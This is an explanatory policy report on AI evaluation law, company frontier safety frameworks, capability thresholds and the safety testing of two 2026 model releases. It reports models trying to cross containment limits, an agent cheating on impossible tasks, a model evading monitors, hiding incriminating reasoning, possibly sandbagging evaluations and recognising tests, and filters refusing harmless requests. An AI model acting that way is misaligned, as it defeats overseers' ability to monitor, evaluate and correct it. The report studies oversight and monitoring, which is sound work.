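Laws on AI evaluation seldom name a scope, but the duties they create imply one. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a specific test. Under the EU AI Act, rights impact assessments are structured reviews and conformity assessments are mostly focused evaluations. Lawmakers have specified less for the most advanced general-purpose models. They expect developers to explain how they will manage severe risks in a document often called a frontier safety framework.

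California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish these frameworks and to cover models they use only internally. According to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the law sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A developer could be fined for skipping an open-ended search that its framework promised, so the penalty gives companies a reason to promise less.

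### The EU's Code of Practice

In the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), Samwald, Bengio and colleagues set out more EU guidance for developers on what to look for. The experts who led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter call the Code a voluntary tool for complying with the AI Act, in a statement among the *AI Act Documents*. The chapter covers only the most advanced models on the EU market, which then included OpenAI's o3. The European Commission has had the power to enforce the underlying obligations since 2 August 2026.

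The chapter combines several scopes. Every signatory has to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This amounts to a structured review with a very short list. Signatories also have to consider whether their model poses other risks on a similar scale, which leaves room for exploration.

The chapter also calls for open-ended testing, but as part of evaluating a risk the developer has already identified. Testers who explore how a model might help a hacker could discover a surprising method of attack, but they would have little reason to notice that the same model discourages patients from seeking care. Finding a new category of risk therefore depends mostly on how the developer draws up its list of risks before this testing, and a developer could do much of that work without testing the model.

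CSET calls the chapter a minimum standard of practice and the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test their models against "a range of foreseeable harms". "Foreseeable" fits the four named risks well. The duty to look for other risks is harder to enforce, because if a developer's list contains nothing new, a regulator cannot easily tell whether the developer searched hard.

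### What company frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0 to 100 per cent. A firm commitment ("we will") scored higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider"). The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process.

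One part of the assessment covers whether a company commits to looking for unknown risks, for example through open-ended red teaming. All 12 companies scored between 0 and 10 per cent on it. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks", but no company described a process for finding categories of risk that nobody had identified.

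| Company | Overall score | Identifying risks, known and unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The overall ranking is a poor guide to which companies promise to look for unknown risks. That search is one of three parts of the second column, alongside classifying known risks and working out how they could lead to harm. If the three parts counted equally, going from no marks to full marks on the search would raise a company's overall score by only about eight points.

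On most subjects, a company could improve its framework by copying a competitor, but no framework offers a good example on unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best provision from any framework on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median of 18 per cent.

These scores are based on companies' written commitments, not their practice. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in 2022, but Stelling and colleagues did not count research papers because a company may no longer do what its papers describe. Anthropic has also released Petri and run auditing games, so its low score on unknown risks doesn't show that it never searches for them. A score can also overstate what a company does. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual published account of its testing.

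The ratings have other limits. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. They also assessed a May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. Still, a written commitment matters even for a company that already explores widely, because without one the company can drop the search when a release is late, and outsiders have no promise to hold it to.

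### Capability thresholds

Most frameworks depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards, or to pausing until it has them. Ideally, according to Stelling and colleagues, a company first states how much risk it will accept, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths. It then chooses a measurable sign of danger and a measure of how well its safeguards work. If the sign of danger reaches its threshold, the safeguard measure has to reach a matching one.

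The frameworks fall well short of this ideal. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often use words such as "severe" without giving a measurable condition.

Many thresholds describe what a model could do. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, all without a person guiding each step. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

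No single score can establish that a model fits the description in a capability threshold, so evaluators have to combine several tests with expert judgement, as they would in a focused evaluation. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold therefore usually takes much broader work than running a specific test with a pass mark.

Even a numerical threshold can require judgement. Anthropic looks at whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. If its researchers finish twice as many projects in a year when the company also hires more staff and buys more computing power, somebody has to estimate how much of the increase came from AI, because nobody can observe how many projects they would have finished without it.

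Descriptions are also easy to revise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a critical review of that model's system card, objects to a change in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The threshold used to cover models that could significantly help people trying to make such weapons. It now covers models that can "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", meaning the expertise of world-leading specialists. A model that saved a weapons team months of work without replacing any of its leading scientists might have crossed the old threshold but would not cross the new one.

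Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic calls this a revision in the policy but a clarification in the system card. He is right that the new threshold is harder to cross. Whether it is worse depends on what most limits people who want to make a novel weapon. Anthropic's wording implies that the shortage of top experts is decisive, whereas Mowshowitz thinks that many smaller obstacles together provide protection, which a model could gradually weaken.

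People still have to decide what happens after a model crosses a threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject recommendations about deploying a model safely, and a committee of its board oversees these decisions.

### Two releases in September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Both companies published accounts of their safety testing, but neither company sorts its evaluations by scope, so the table below involves some judgement.

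| Scope | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory assessment | Partly: an automated audit across thousands of simulated scenarios | Partly: attempts by staff and outsiders to find new jailbreaks |
| Structured review | Tests under the headings of usage policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity | Tests of browsing, office work, high-risk requests and protections for under-18s |
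| Focused evaluation | Several kinds of evidence on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI research | Cyber ability; whether monitors can detect misbehaviour |
| Specific test | How often the model tries to cross containment boundaries | Whether known jailbreaks still work; how often a monitor flags the model on 54,000 coding tasks |

The clearest decisions about safeguards rested on focused evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, across a range of evaluations, and it still had several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic therefore released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as two other recent models.

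Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves work, but repeated comparisons can miss a gradual trend. If each new model were 5 per cent better than the last, no single step would look important, yet the fifteenth would be about twice as capable as the original. Anthropic reduces this problem by also checking for particular weaknesses, which gives it a fixed point of comparison as long as the list stays the same.

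Opus 5.5 matched or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity evaluation in the card. In response, Anthropic temporarily widened its safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to make its filters block fewer harmless requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that the company sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead.

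In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability. It later concluded that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI planned to let only a group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first. It also isolated the model more strictly, encrypted saved copies, monitored everything it did and introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use.

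The blocking evaluation could become an important use of broader testing, because it applies before staff start using a model. The safety overview doesn't specify which result would lead OpenAI to block a model.

Outside evaluators had a smaller part in the decision on Opus 5.5. METR (2026) examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR's own testing used five tasks and ten business days of access. The system card describes external findings as consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the pace of its development has not undergone a sustained doubling. The claim is fair but modest, since METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text.

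Broader evaluations affected general judgements about risk more than they affected particular safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model achieved the best result so far on the company's automated behaviour audit. Anthropic had extended its alignment testing to longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Impossible tasks are a sensible addition because METR found that agents in the Hugging Face break-in often began looking for ways to cheat after receiving one.

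Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses such an audit, the alignment assessment, as one of four kinds of evidence for its claim that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The other three are experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, and the training that the current models received. The report also notes that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could weaken the evidence from both earlier models and the latest audit.

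Anthropic sums up such arguments in a short verbal rating. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, the company said it had assessed another model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk. In the card for Opus 5.5, it rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, as it had in the August report. The first rating covers a single model and the second is an overall assessment, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the risk rose.

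Both releases went ahead despite some unfavourable results. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did worse than its predecessor on requests about tracking people and running influence operations. When tested without the safeguards in users' versions, it also refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. But it tried to get around its assigned limits about 85 per cent less often than two earlier models, and Help Net Security reports that every attempt was of low severity and that the model disclosed each one itself.

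OpenAI's Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's coding tasks. But Astra is also less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it can sometimes evade monitors when told to. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the drop may be due to weaker detection. OpenAI's other alignment evaluations also favoured Astra, so at least some of the improvement is probably real.

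The same findings weaken any future claim that a model similar to Astra falls below a capability threshold, because Astra could deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection when researchers pushed it to. They do not cast doubt on the conclusion that Astra reached the Critical level, because a model cannot fake an ability it lacks on a properly scored task. OpenAI notes that its evidence comes largely from tests where it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it had seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside ordinary text.

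### The dispute over early standards

People who want regulators to adopt defined tests soon can argue that a company cannot break a vague promise. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing major actions, including pausing development. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its commitments.

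xAI provides the best evidence for this view. The company's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cyber abilities. The final framework, published the following month, no longer contained them. Outsiders could notice the change only because the draft had been specific. With a vague draft, there would have been nothing to compare with Grok 4's results.

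Defined tests also make companies easier to compare. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent. Both ratings may be reasonable, since AI Lab Watch covered more than written frameworks. But a buyer or legislator can't tell from them which company takes more care, and a company can quote whichever rating it prefers.

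Bogen's report for CDT accepts that a flawed metric can help hold companies accountable, but warns that fixing metrics too soon hides the harms they omit. Company frameworks provide some evidence that this already happens. Measurability is one of the conditions that OpenAI and Meta use to decide which risks to include. Cohere leaves out the risk that AI systems will act autonomously or copy themselves, on the grounds that studies of it lack mature methods. By this reasoning, a company has to do less about a danger when researchers know little about it.

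A metric can also stop being useful soon after everyone adopts it. In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are saturated and that the company now relies on impressions instead. OpenAI had to revise some of its alignment evaluations within three weeks of releasing Astra. If a regulator had written the original versions into law, changing them might have taken years.

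The GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face break-in also support the cautious side. In both cases, the scores didn't measure the most important problem. This is good evidence against relying only on defined tests, but weaker evidence against using them at all.

There is no evidence on whether open-ended requirements or defined tests lead to fewer injuries or accidents, because nobody has compared similar developers under different rules. A defined measure does not guarantee good enforcement. New York City's Local Law 144 specifies a ratio to calculate, but the city enforced the law poorly and found few violations, though a vaguer law might not have worked better.

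Regulators could resolve much of the disagreement by specifying how to search for harms instead of which harms to test for. A rule could require 500 hours of open-ended testing by people whom the developer does not employ, a positive control to check that they can find a planted fault, and a written reply to every serious finding. An inspector could check each requirement without knowing in advance what the testers would find. A company might still hire testers who know little about its users, so the rule would also have to specify who chooses them.

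Regulators could also let developers change thresholds and tests, as long as they report results under both the old and new versions for a time. OpenAI (2026) did something close to this on 22 September, when it noted in Astra's full system card that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. If Anthropic did the same for novel weapons, readers could see whether a model stayed below the threshold because its abilities were limited or because the wording had changed.
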